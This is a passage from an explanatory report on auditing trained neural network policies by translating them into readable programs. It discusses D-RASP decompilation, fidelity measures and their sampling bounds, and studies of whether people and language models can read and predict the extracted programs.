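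- `aggregate` converts the scores into weights and takes a weighted average of some value v over the positions up to i:

result(i) = ∑ w(i, j) v(j), where w(i, j) = exp α(i, j) / ∑ exp α(i, k), with the last sum over all k up to i.

If `select` gives a very high score to the position just before i, the average is the previous token. If the program has no `select`, all the weights are equal and the average is each token's share of the sequence so far. D-RASP also has an operation that applies a function at each position separately, and `project`, which converts a result into a score for each possible output.

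For a transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the method recovered this program:

```
1. a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
2. logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
3. prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "babc" with a marker at each end, making six tokens. The empty brackets in line 1 mean there is no `select`, so at the final marker `a1` contains each distinct token's share of the sequence: 1/3 for b and 1/6 each for a, c and the two markers. Line 2 ignores the markers and multiplies each character's share by a large constant to get the score for outputting that character. Line 3 converts the scores into probabilities, and b gets a probability close to 1.

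Bakalova (2026) points out, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that this program works for a string of any length. This is an advantage over circuit discovery, an established way of finding which parts of a network produce a behavior, because circuits usually apply to inputs of one length and format.

### Rewriting the network exactly

The method first translates the whole network into D-RASP and then removes what it can. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. The vector starts as the sum of a part for the token and a part for the position, and each component adds its output to this sum. The translation separates the sums by creating a variable for every path by which information can reach a component, such as "the tokens, as averaged by the first attention head".

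An attention head scores a pair of positions by multiplying their vectors. If each vector is the sum of a token variable and a position variable, the product (token + position) × (token + position) expands into four terms, and each becomes its own `select`.

Layer normalization, a standard rescaling step, subtracts the mean of a vector x and divides by its standard deviation σ(x). Because σ(x) depends on all the paths at once, the contribution of one path cannot be separated from the rest. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace 1/σ(x) with negligible effect on the network's outputs. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the network for every input.

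This program is as opaque as the network, and much longer. A network with one layer and one attention head becomes a program of 13 lines. With four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of `select` lines grows with the square of the number of variables. A network with four such layers becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

### Pruning by intervention

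To find the lines that matter, Huang and colleagues intervene in the computation. They replace the information on a connection between two components with a constant that is the same for every input. If the network's outputs stay the same, the connection carried nothing the task needed, and the corresponding lines can go. In practice, the method gives every connection an adjustable gate and trains all the gates together to minimize

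difference from the original outputs + λ × number of connections kept.

A larger λ gives a shorter program that matches the network less well. The method removes large groups of paths first, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines. It then tries to replace the remaining tables of numbers with named operations from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position".

The researchers repeat this with different values of λ and choose the shortest program that matches the network on at least 90% of random test inputs, a threshold they set by common sense. To match on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the network at every position that counts toward the task. Two of the published programs fell below the threshold, at 80% and 86%, after the final step, which replaces tables with named operations.

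Pruning also makes the result depend on test inputs again, which decompilation was supposed to avoid. The full translation covers every input, but the pruned program keeps only what mattered for the sampled inputs. Suppose a network in the corridor has learned Program A, and the auditor prunes its translation using only states with the coin at cell 9. Replacing the coin's position with the constant 9 changes none of the network's actions in those states, so pruning could turn Program A into Program B. To prevent this, the auditor has to include states with the coin in other cells before pruning, as with extraction.

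### What the programs revealed

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. All training inputs were at most 50 tokens long. The researchers then tested whether each network could handle inputs of up to 150 tokens, an ability called length generalization. For each task, they kept the network that generalized best:

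| Task type | Generalized | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalize | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Much of a network can be superfluous. On the most frequent character task, the network with 16,201,616 lines and a one-layer network with 56 lines both shrank to the same three-line program. The researchers also trained ten one-layer networks from different random starting points. Pruning left seven different patterns of connections, but all ten gave the same program.

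Some programs contain methods that would be hard to guess from a network's outputs. One network checks strings of opening and closing brackets nested at most four deep. Its program needs the number of unclosed brackets, but `aggregate` gives only each symbol's share of the sequence. The program therefore uses the start marker, which occurs exactly once, so its share is one divided by the sequence's length. The program allows another opening bracket only while the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the marker's share. After four opening brackets, their share is 4/5 and the marker's is 1/5, so the program allows no more.

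An auditor can also use a mechanism to choose inputs to test. In the program for a network that copies strings without repeated tokens, the first `aggregate` records which token came before each position. The second finds the position after the token just written and copies the token there. To copy "dac", the program writes "d", finds the position after "d", and writes "a". In "dadc", two positions come after "d", so the program would have no basis for choosing between "a" and "c". The network's training and test strings contained no repetitions, so this weakness could not show up in its scores. The auditor would still need to run the network on strings like "dadc", because parts removed by pruning might affect its output there.

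### Why a translation can fail

Huang and colleagues expected the link between length generalization and decompilation because earlier theoretical work had proposed that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. They interpret a failed decompilation as a sign that the network relies on tangled heuristics and therefore has no short program to recover.

Some of their further tests support this interpretation. When they kept the original layer normalization, most of the networks that had failed still needed a large share of their connections. They also took six networks that were nearly perfect at the training length but poor on long inputs, and tried to match them only at the training length. Three became decompilable, but the other three did not.

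Decompilation can also fail because of the method's assumptions. The networks for five formal languages scored 100% on the longest inputs but could not be decompiled, because a constant could not replace the rescaling in layer normalization. One of these languages consists of brackets nested at most three deep, although the method succeeded at maximum depths of two, four and twelve. A network that makes no errors at three times its training length is unlikely to be relying on heuristics. For another of the five languages, though, theory predicts that no suitable RASP program exists.

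The link between generalizing to long inputs and being decompilable is also looser than it appears in the table. Of ten networks trained on three interleaved majority problems, none generalized to long inputs, but two could be decompiled. On a copying task, all ten generalized, but only seven could be decompiled.

Whether a translation succeeds also depends on the target language. MIPS, which looks for whole numbers and bits, failed to translate a network that finds the most frequent item, but the same task takes three lines in D-RASP, which is built around averages. The two methods worked on different kinds of networks, so this is not a direct comparison. Still, it shows why an auditor cannot infer from one failed translation that a network has learned something disorderly. It makes more sense to record that the method gave no answer and try another, such as the search for counterexamples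 that exposed the email network.

Successfully decompiling a network doesn't show that it learned the intended rule either. A network that had learned program B might be easy to decompile, because B is short and would work just as reliably in a longer corridor, where it would still always walk to the wall.

### The distance from human demonstrations

None of these networks learned from recordings of people. Koul and colleagues trained the networks for their simplest tasks to imitate a known optimal policy, and their game-playing networks learned from reward. The networks in the MIPS and D-RASP experiments learned from computer-generated correct answers. The transformers had at most four layers, and each learned a single task.

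A policy that copies people could be harder to translate even at the same size, because people are inconsistent and the network may learn their variations along with the rule behind them. Decompilation might then produce longer programs, as PLUNDER did with human drivers, since pruning would tend to keep another connection for each habit that affects the network's actions.

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. They find it more plausible that one contains short programs for particular tasks. Other researchers have found the two-step copying mechanism, known as an induction head, in real language models, but nobody has yet tested whether this decompilation method can extract it from one.

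## Fidelity: whether the program acts as the network does

An audit's first premise is that the program acts as the deployed network does in the states that will arise. Researchers usually support this premise with one number, the percentage of test states in which the program and the network choose the same action. That percentage depends on which states they tested, and it gives harmless and disastrous differences the same weight.

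### Three measures

Let π_T be the network's policy and π_S the program's, with the letters standing for teacher and student. Let d be a distribution of states, which specifies how often each state comes up in the comparison. The simplest measure is agreement:

agreement = P(π_S(s) = π_T(s)), with s drawn from d.

Two policies rarely output exactly the same steering angle, so for continuous actions engineers use the average distance between the outputs instead.

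The second measure compares results. If J(π) is the average return of a policy, then

return gap = J(π_T) − J(π_S).

The third measure weights each disagreement by its cost, using the network's expected returns V(s) and Q(s, a) from VIPER:

average cost = E[V(s) − Q(s, π_S(s))], with s drawn from d.

VIPER's sampling weight is based on the worst available action, whereas this formula uses the action the program chooses. A disagreement therefore counts as zero if the program's action leads to as much reward as the network's.

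Bastani and colleagues prove that the second and third measures are linked. If d consists of the states the program itself visits, the average cost multiplied by the number of steps equals the return gap. Costs can be negative, because the program sometimes chooses better than the network, so large disagreements may cancel out and leave a return gap of zero. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* prevents this cancellation in a related measure by adding up absolute values.

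The choice of states can change the result completely. Suppose the network in the corridor has learned Program B, which walks to the wall, and the auditor has extracted Program A, which walks to the coin. The walker starts at cell 0, the coin is equally likely to be in any cell, and each visited state counts once:

| States compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations, with the coin at cell 9 | 100% |
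| States that A visits | 84% |
| States that B visits | 46% |

Program A stops at the coin, so it never enters most of the states in which it and the network act differently. An auditor who runs the program and queries the network in the states it visits would report 84% agreement. If the company deploys the network, the relevant figure is 46%, which the auditor can find only by running the network.

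A percentage should also be compared with a baseline. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks to balance a pole on a cart and described each by a set of rules that link conditions to actions. For two of the networks, 58% of the distinct rules across both sets were shared. The sets had 77 conditions in common and gave the same action for each. Yet on 10,000 new states, the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. There were two possible actions, and always guessing each network's most common action would have been right 51.3% of the time. The networks' returns were 500 and 131, so their different behavior is not surprising, but nobody could have predicted it from the overlap between their rules.

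### When agreement and return point in opposite directions

Concrete numbers make clear how, in Bastani and colleagues' example, the student that agrees more with its teacher can earn less. Suppose the states form a row from −9 to 9 and the walker starts at 0. A reward of 30 lies just below state −8, and a reward of 29.5 lies at state 9. An episode lasts at most 30 steps and ends when the walker collects a reward or leaves the row. The network walks left to −8, moves down and earns 30. One student always goes left and the other always goes right:

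| Student | Same action as the network | Return | Total cost of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 9 of 10 visited states | 0 | 30 |
| Always right | 1 of 10 visited states | 29.5 | 0.5 |

The student that goes left misses the one turn that matters. The student that goes right disagrees with the network nine times, but the first eight disagreements don't reduce the achievable reward, because the network could still turn around and reach the larger reward in time. Only the step from 8 to 9 reduces it, by committing the walker to the smaller reward.

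An engineer who needs a controller should choose the student that goes right, but an auditor who used it to describe the network would predict the wrong action in nine of the ten states. If the two rewards were equal, the returns would be identical and the description would be just as wrong. Equal return is therefore weak evidence of equal behavior. A low total cost is also weak evidence, because it doesn't measure anything that the reward leaves out.

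In practice, too, a student can disagree with its teacher in many states without performing much worse. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, trained a small network to imitate a handwritten script that aims and shoots in the video game Doom. Here the network is the student, but the comparison is the same. When both acted under the same delays, the network disagreed with the script in 22.7% of the states it reached, yet its hit rate was only 5.8 percentage points lower (95% interval 4.0 to 7.5). In another scene, where the script was a weaker player, the network outperformed it.

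A low disagreement rate does limit the return gap, but often too loosely to be useful. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* proves that the gap is at most

2Rε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the disagreement rate over the states the network visits, R is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and γ is the factor by which a reward loses value with each step of delay. In the study's key-and-door task, both R and γ are 0.99, so the formula multiplies ε by 19,800. The programs extracted from well-trained networks had a disagreement rate of about 5%, which allows a gap of about 990, although no policy in this task can earn more than 0.812. The actual gap was 0.073, in the programs' favor.

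Weighting each disagreement by how much it worsens the outcome gave a limit of exactly 0.073. That calculation requires a complete model of the environment. It also gives almost no weight to states the network rarely visits, so an unintended rule that matters only in unusual situations would barely affect the result.

### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose an auditor compares the program and the network in n states drawn independently from d and finds no disagreement. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

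p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 10,000 clean samples, the disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.03%. At that rate, a 1,000-step episode would have 0.3 expected disagreements and, if they occur independently, roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one. To bound that chance at 1%, the auditor would need about 300,000 clean samples.

Published checks can be much smaller. In its control tasks, *From Black Box to Executable Logic* compared each finished Prolog program with a reference version of the same rules on at least 500 sampled states and found no difference. On its own, a sample of 500 with no disagreements is compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 0.6%, or six in 1,000 steps. A few observed disagreements raise that limit. The formula that Wang and colleagues distilled from a simulated grass-eating agent was wrong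 on 3 of 512 random inputs, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.5% on such inputs.

The samples also need to be independent, but successive states in an episode are not. The coin in the corridor stays in the same cell for a whole episode, so ten episodes cover at most ten coin positions, however many states the auditor records.

The most serious limitation is that the bound applies only to the distribution d. A and B differ in 54% of all the states in the corridor, but an auditor who draws 10,000 states from the corridor demonstrations will never see them disagree, and can correctly conclude that they differ in at most 0.03% of states drawn this way.

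### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

A few researchers have tested readable substitutes outside the range of their training data, though mostly for models that make predictions rather than choose actions. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict California house prices from data covering the middle 80% of incomes, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. Within that range, the formula reproduced about 65% of the variance in the network's predictions. The figure stayed at about 65% in the highest tenth of incomes but fell to 29% in the lowest tenth, a difference that could not have been predicted from the result within the training range.

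A steady fidelity figure does not show that the network is still working well. Within the training range, the formula predicted actual prices much less accurately than the network did. In the highest tenth of incomes, fidelity held up, but the formula was more accurate than the network.

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of language models behaved like the originals on familiar kinds of test data but less so on unfamiliar ones, such as programming languages absent from the training data. On the unfamiliar data, they often did worse than the originals. An auditor who relied on a simplified version could therefore blame the network for faults that only the simplified version has.

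Another approach is to compare how two models respond when one part of the input changes. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, gave eleven language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then removed one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's answer shifted. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence in its answers accounted for 72% of the variance in the other's, but its shifts accounted for only 45% of the variance in the other's shifts. The models agreed more on the answers than on which sentences mattered. Part of this gap arose because many questions had an obvious answer, and the gap narrowed when the researchers compared only questions with the same correct answer.

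These were language models used as substitutes for one another, but an auditor can apply the same test to a program and a network. In the corridor, moving the coin without moving the walker can change A's action but never B's.

### Searching for disagreements

An auditor can also search for states where the program and the network disagree, rather than rely on a random sample to include one. In a task as small as the corridor, they can query the network in every state. For recurrent networks, Weiss and colleagues' method searches for counterexamples.

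For larger tasks, the auditor can use the program's branches to choose which states to query. If the program is A and the network has learned B, one query in the branch where A outputs "left" is enough. Any of the 45 states in that branch will reveal the difference, because B never moves left.

Suppose the program is B and the network has learned A. B has two branches, one for cells 0 to 8 and one for cell 9. The network disagrees with B in half of the states in the first branch and nine-tenths of those in the second, so if the auditor picks one state at random from each, the two queries find at least one disagreement 95% of the time. But B's code never mentions the coin's position, and an auditor who varied only the inputs in the code and left the coin at cell 9 would find no disagreement. The inputs a program ignores are therefore among the most important to vary.

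*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) grows a decision tree that gradually takes over decisions from a language model, and uses disagreements between the two to refine the tree. Each rule starts broad. When the language model contradicts a rule, the method splits the rule at the first feature that distinguishes the new situation from the earlier one. A rule can act alone only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode. If the language model keeps contradicting a rule, the method returns the situations covered by that rule to the language model. The tree therefore becomes more detailed where it has been wrong, but a rule stays broad until a situation contradicts it.

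### Rudin's objection to explaining opaque models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explaining an opaque model is often the wrong goal. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, but one that differs from the model is wrong somewhere, and the people relying on it may not know where. Rudin concluded that people making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model in the first place.

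*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) trains a small, readable model with 50,000 parameters to imitate a network with 6 million. The paper acknowledges that Rudin might prefer to discard the network and use the small model for predictions.

One reply is that an imperfect program can still suggest what to test. If an extracted program never uses the coin's position, the auditor can move the coin and watch what the network does. If the network walks past the coin, the fault is real, however inaccurate the program is elsewhere.

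This reply does not help an auditor who wants to clear the network, because a fault missing from the program may still be present in the network, and the auditor has no lead to follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, makes this point about readable substitutes for a model's internal computation. If researchers search a substitute for a mechanism of deception and find none, they have learned only that they found none in the substitute.

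A readable model may perform worse than the network, and the size of the loss varies by task. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, the most detailed rule lists matched the networks on Acrobot to within the noise (an average return of −84.7 against −84.3). On LunarLander, they scored 155 against the networks' 221, even with about 300 rules. An organization might reasonably accept the small loss on Acrobot but not the larger one on LunarLander.

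Such comparisons can understate how well readable models perform, because the readable model that imitates a network most closely is not necessarily the best at the task. Eshbaugh compared three models of medical insurance costs. The network explained 87% of the variance in costs, and a linear formula fitted directly to the data explained 78%. A linear formula fitted to the network's predictions explained 92% of the variance in those predictions but only 67% of the variance in costs. Someone who takes Rudin's advice should therefore also train a readable model on the task itself, as Qiu and Zhu did for robot control, before deciding that readability sacrifices too much performance.

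### Deploying the program or deploying the network

If an organization deploys the program instead of the network, fidelity to the network no longer matters. Engineers can improve the program, for instance by editing its rules, as in the Prolog study. But they have to test it from scratch in the states its own actions lead to, because the network's test results do not apply to it. For example, the tree that VIPER extracted for a simplified version of Pong had a flaw that the original network lacked.

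If the organization deploys the network, the auditor needs a way to apply conclusions about the program to the network. When both start in the same state and face the same chance events, they follow the same path until they first disagree. Let ε be their disagreement rate over the states the program visits. The chance that they disagree within T steps is then at most Tε, so if the program is proven never to break a safety rule, the network breaks it in at most a fraction Tε of episodes.

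If 10,000 samples contain no disagreements, the disagreement rate could still be 0.03%, which makes this fraction 30% for an episode of 1,000 steps. A 30% limit on how often a car hits a pedestrian would be unacceptable. Most disagreements may be harmless, but the fidelity figure doesn't measure harm.

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* extracted decision trees from networks that control a team of drones. The trees matched the networks in 97.9% of held-out states. At that rate, they would disagree about four times per drone over a full episode of 200 steps, so the Tε bound is useless.

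The researchers therefore simulated the original networks. For seven drones, the chance of a collision was 0.41% in the analysis of the trees and 0.38% in the simulations. Across the safety properties, the two methods differed by less than 0.6 percentage points. The simulations are good evidence that the networks were safe in the simulated conditions, but the proofs about the trees do not extend that evidence to other conditions.

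An organization could also run the program alongside the deployed network and record every state in which their actions differ. These records would come from states that arise in use, which no test set is guaranteed to cover. The auditor would have to examine the network directly in each recorded state, because the program predicted the wrong action there.

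## Readability: whether a person can foresee what the program does

An auditor who misreads a program can reach wrong conclusions about the network, even if the two match in every state. An audit therefore rests on a second premise, that a reader can foresee what the program does. The best test would be to have people read a program and count how often they predict its actions correctly. Researchers more often measure the program's size or ask people how readable it is.

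### Following one decision and grasping the whole

The machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton (2018) uses the word simulatability for a person's ability to work through a model themselves. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* explains that this can mean either that a person can reproduce the calculation that leads from a single state to an action, or that they can read through the whole model and understand it.

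These two senses can rank the same models in opposite orders. Compare a balanced decision tree, in which every decision takes 12 tests, with a small network that has four inputs, four hidden units and two outputs:

| Model | Work for one decision | Size of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 12 comparisons | 4,095 tests and 4,096 outcomes |
| Network | 24 multiplications, plus additions | 30 numbers |

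VIPER's decision tree for the half-cheetah robot had nearly 4,900 tests. A person could follow a tree of that size to an action in a minute or so but would probably never read all of it. A small network whose 30 numbers fit on an index card still takes two dozen multiplications per decision. Lipton argues that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree.

A short model can still be hard to grasp as a whole. The same study prints a policy for mountain car, the hill-climbing task. With p for the car's position and v for its velocity, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

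- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- no push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

A reader could calculate every action correctly and still misunderstand the policy. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes right. If v is −0.01 instead, it pushes left. After trying a few states like these, the reader might conclude that the policy pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, like the one-symbol policy that Hein and colleagues found. But at p = 0.3 and v = 0.05, the scores are −0.68, 0.44 and 0.24, so the car coasts.

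Neither sense covers a policy's consequences over time. The corridor program that moves right in cells 0 to 4 and left in cells 5 to 9 fits in one sentence, and anyone can give its action in any cell. But to foresee that the walker will end up stepping back and forth between cells 4 and 5, a reader has to apply the program several times in a row.

### Scoring programs by size and running time

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* uses proxies instead. It estimates the effort of following one decision from the time a policy takes to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the size of its code in bytes.

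Both numbers depend heavily on how the policy is written. In earlier work on a system called INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that the same decision trees ran several times faster as plain Python than inside a standard machine learning library. The later study therefore "unfolds" every policy into plain Python that performs operations one after another, without hiding any in library calls. Without this step, small and large policies of the same type scored almost the same, although earlier research had found that a tree's size affects how readable people find it.

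The researchers extracted about 40,000 policies from trained networks: roughly 35,000 for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. They compared linear formulas, ordinary trees, trees that test combinations of inputs, and small networks. After unfolding, trees scored better than networks on running time. Networks could score better on code size than trees with a similar number of parameters, which is consistent with Lipton's argument.

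The type of policy that best balanced readability and reward depended on the task. It was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong, whichever measure the researchers used. Simpler policies did not always perform worse. On LunarLander, the researchers could simplify policies up to a point without losing reward, and on Pong only fairly simple policies solved the game. The number of inputs was the strongest predictor of both scores.

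These measures are useful for comparing thousands of policies, but they leave out much of what makes code readable. Renaming `coin` to `c` makes Program A shorter in bytes but harder to understand. A processor multiplies by 30.830 about as easily as it compares two numbers, but a person finds the multiplication harder. The method also has trouble with loops whose length depends on the state, because the unfolded program would change size from one step to the next.

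A program from the INTERPRETER work shows how little size can say about the effort of reading. Kohler and colleagues extracted it from a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of nitrogen about 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program reproduces the expert's actions exactly with only five tests, but every test subtracts some other quantity from `nitrogen`. One of them is:

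```
nitrogen - days_planting < -17.50
```

The program subtracts days from nitrogen, which makes no physical sense, and days 45 and 80 appear nowhere in the code. The arithmetic works if `nitrogen` is the total applied so far. After the first dose the total is 27, and 27 − 45 = −18, so the test first succeeds on day 45. After the second dose the total is 62, and 62 − 80 = −18, so the same threshold triggers another dose on day 80. A reader who already knows the expert's schedule can work this out, but an auditor trying to discover the schedule from the program would find it much harder.

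### Paying for a shorter program

Some designers limit the size of a program in advance. ProRL (2026), a system that produces programs for scheduling, caps their depth at 4. If each level were a yes-or-no test, a decision would take at most four tests and the program could distinguish at most 16 cases. A person can read a program that small, but the limit rules out better schedules that depend on distinguishing more cases.

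How much a limit on tree size reduces performance depends on the task. In the INTERPRETER experiments, trees with 16 nodes outperformed the networks they imitated on Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or outperformed the networks in six of eight Atari games. In Tennis and on a simulated walking robot, even 64 nodes were too few.

The Tennis result also suggests that the arrangement of a program can matter as much as its length. Kohler and colleagues extracted two 32-node trees, one for when the player is on the upper side of the net and one for the lower side, and a single test chooses between them. This pair played better than one 64-node tree. It should also be easier to read, because a reader can study each side of the net separately, but nobody tested this with people.

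Researchers can also print a shorter program than the one they test. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extracted trees from game-playing networks and cut the printed versions to three levels for legibility, but reported scores for the full trees. The paper therefore doesn't measure the fidelity of the trees it prints.

### Ratings of readability

In a study for INTERPRETER, nineteen machine learning practitioners looked at four policies for Pong, each from a different method. One was INTERPRETER's tree program, and the others included a set of polynomial equations and a long list of rules. The participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on four questions: whether they could tell how much each input mattered, whether they could follow how the policy used it, whether they trusted the policy to choose the right action for the right reason, and whether they could correct the policy. The tree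 program got the highest ratings.

These ratings record participants' impressions of the policies. Participants were told they did not have to read the policies carefully and only needed to understand the principle of each. The questionnaire had no questions about what a policy would do in a particular position, so a participant who had misread the program could still rate it 10. INTERPRETER's published Pong program checks the opponent's paddle in one of its six decisions, and a trust rating does not show whether any participant noticed this.

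The comparison is still informative about format, because a person who glances at four polynomials with dozens of coefficients and at a page of nested `if` statements can probably tell which they would rather work with. But an auditor has to work with the program before approving it, and preferring a format is not evidence that they will read the program correctly.

### Asking people to predict

Two related studies asked people to work out a program's actions. The first is *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). SILVER is a method that uses each input's influence on a network's choices to build a readable substitute for the network. Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning saw situations from the game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and inferred which action the tree would choose.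 The researchers recorded their answers and response times, and after four questions the participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network calculates from the screen, and none has a known meaning. Following one path through the tree looks like this:

```
Feature 12 at most 14,173.283?   yes
Feature 4  at most  2,304.729?   yes
Feature 2  at most  6,694.608?   yes   ->  action 7
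```

If the three features are about 6,893, 765 and 6,188, the answer is action 7. Anyone who can compare numbers can get this right without knowing whether the player is chasing food or running from a ghost. The task therefore measures only Lipton's first sense of simulatability. A correct answer shows that the participant can follow the tree's rules, but an auditor also needs to know what the tree is doing.

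Qian, Nguyen and colleagues conclude that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent. Their study design cannot support this conclusion because every participant worked with the same kind of model, so there was no other representation to compare it with.

The ReShap study repeated the task with 50 people. It presents their answers, response times and trust ratings as charts and gives no overall accuracy in the text. It is also unclear which tree the participants used. The four published questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, the features on the path above. But the tree in the ReShap paper first tests feature 13, for which the questions give no value, so the results may concern the tree from 2025.

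Qian, Guo and Zhao acknowledge that their image features have no explicit meaning, and their tree for LunarLander shows how much named inputs help. For a spacecraft with a vertical velocity of −0.58 and almost no rotation, the path is:

```
vertical velocity at most -0.05?   yes
angular velocity  at most  0.02?   yes
vertical velocity at most -0.10?   yes   ->  fire main engine
```

This path is as long as the one for Ms. Pac-Man, but a reader can put it into words (the craft is falling, so it brakes), judge whether it makes sense, and guess what the tree does in similar states. A reader can't do any of this with features 12, 4 and 2.

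### Explanations that people cannot check

Another approach gives people an explanation in ordinary language instead of code. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use DAgger to extract a decision tree from an agent's behavior. They then ask a language model to explain the action chosen in a given state, using only the tests on the tree's path to that action.

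One example comes from a simulated search and rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. An engineer who walks east past some rubble might be exploring first and clearing later, or might be on the way to other rubble. The path through the tree helps a reader tell these apart. If the tests on that path only check which rooms the engineer has explored, the engineer is probably exploring.

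Participants in the study predicted the agent's next actions more accurately when they had these explanations. This accuracy is better evidence of understanding than a rating, because a prediction can turn out wrong. Participants also found the explanations about as helpful for predicting actions as a human expert's, and preferred them to those from the comparison methods.

However, Zhang and colleagues observed that laypeople struggle to notice when an explanation contains invented facts. Their method reduces these inventions, but the finding matters for any audit that relies on explanations. If readers cannot tell a false explanation from a true one, their satisfaction with an explanation is not evidence that it is accurate. Readers who are shown the decision path can check the explanation against it.

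### What a good test of reading would ask

A prediction test can also overstate how well a reader understands a program, depending on which states it includes. Suppose an auditor reads Program B, which walks to the wall, and mistakes it for Program A, which walks to the coin. If the test uses only the ten states with the coin at cell 9, the auditor will predict every action correctly. Over all 100 states, they would get 46 right. A single question with the walker at cell 6 and the coin at cell 4 would reveal the mistake.

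A useful test would therefore concentrate on states where a plausible misreading leads to a different action, and would include some questions about where an episode ends. It would be easy to score, since the researcher can run the program to get the right answers. It could also compare groups who read the same policy in different notations, to see whether readers make fewer errors with a tree or a formula. None of the studies above combines these features.

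### When the reader is a language model

A language model can read thousands of lines of code, so a program that is too long for a person to read may still be inspectable. The auditor then has to decide how far to trust the model's analysis.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict an agent's next action from either the path through the decision tree or a record of the agent's states and actions. For agents that explore before clearing rubble or rescuing victims, in situations that fit more than one plan, GPT-4 was right 90% of the time with the path and 5% with the record. For agents that prioritize clearing rubble and rescuing victims, the path sometimes lowered accuracy. When those agents were pursuing a short-term goal, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with the path and 75% with the record. Each figure rests on only 20 cases, ten with the engineer and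 ten with the medic, and current models would probably do better, but the results show that a tree does not help equally with every behavior.

The same experiment measured prediction and explanation separately. When the exploring agents had a long-term goal, GPT-4 correctly predicted 95% of the next actions from the path but named the right goal in only 25% of its explanations. An auditor who checked only the predictions would have trusted the explanations too much.

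Language models can also produce explanations that sound informative but add nothing. For the ReShap tree, a model was asked to translate the numbers into a reason that fits the game. Its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This is accurate, but it only repeats the path through the tree. The features have no known meaning, so a more satisfying explanation would have been a guess.

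When a program's inputs have familiar names, a language model asked to explain the program may explain the task instead. Kohler and colleagues raise this objection to a method that uses a language model to explain polynomial policies for Atari games. They suspect that such explanations come more from what the model learned about the games in training than from any understanding of the polynomials.

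Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2024), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose measuring a program's readability with two language models. One explains the program in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the explanation alone. The more closely the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the higher the readability score, so the score does not depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. If the first model described Program B as walking to the coin, the second would write something like Program A, and the mismatch in behavior would lower Program B's score.

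A high score does not guarantee that a person can understand the program. An explanation that paraphrases the code line by line would allow a perfect reconstruction without making the program any clearer. The first model might also omit a detail that the second fills in because both make the same assumption. A high score for a program of 10,000 lines would show that language models can handle it, but not that the person responsible for the audit can. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* also argues that querying language models is too inefficient for experiments with tens of thousands of policies.

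An auditor can check a model's reading of a program the same way as a person's, by asking it to predict what the program will do and then running the program to compare. The auditor can also repeat the questions with the names `position` and `coin` replaced by `x` and `y`. If the model wrongly predicts that Program B will turn back for the coin with the original names, but predicts the action correctly with the neutral ones, it was relying on what coins usually mean in games rather than on the code.

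## Reaching a verdict: unintended rules and formal proofs

The third premise of an audit is that a reader, or a check against a written specification, can distinguish intended rules from unintended ones. Otherwise, an auditor can have an accurate program, predict its every action, and still approve an unintended rule because nothing about it looks wrong. A reader can use general knowledge to notice a fault that nobody thought to look for. A computer can check every case against a specification, but only for the property that somebody wrote down.

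### A Pong agent that followed its opponent

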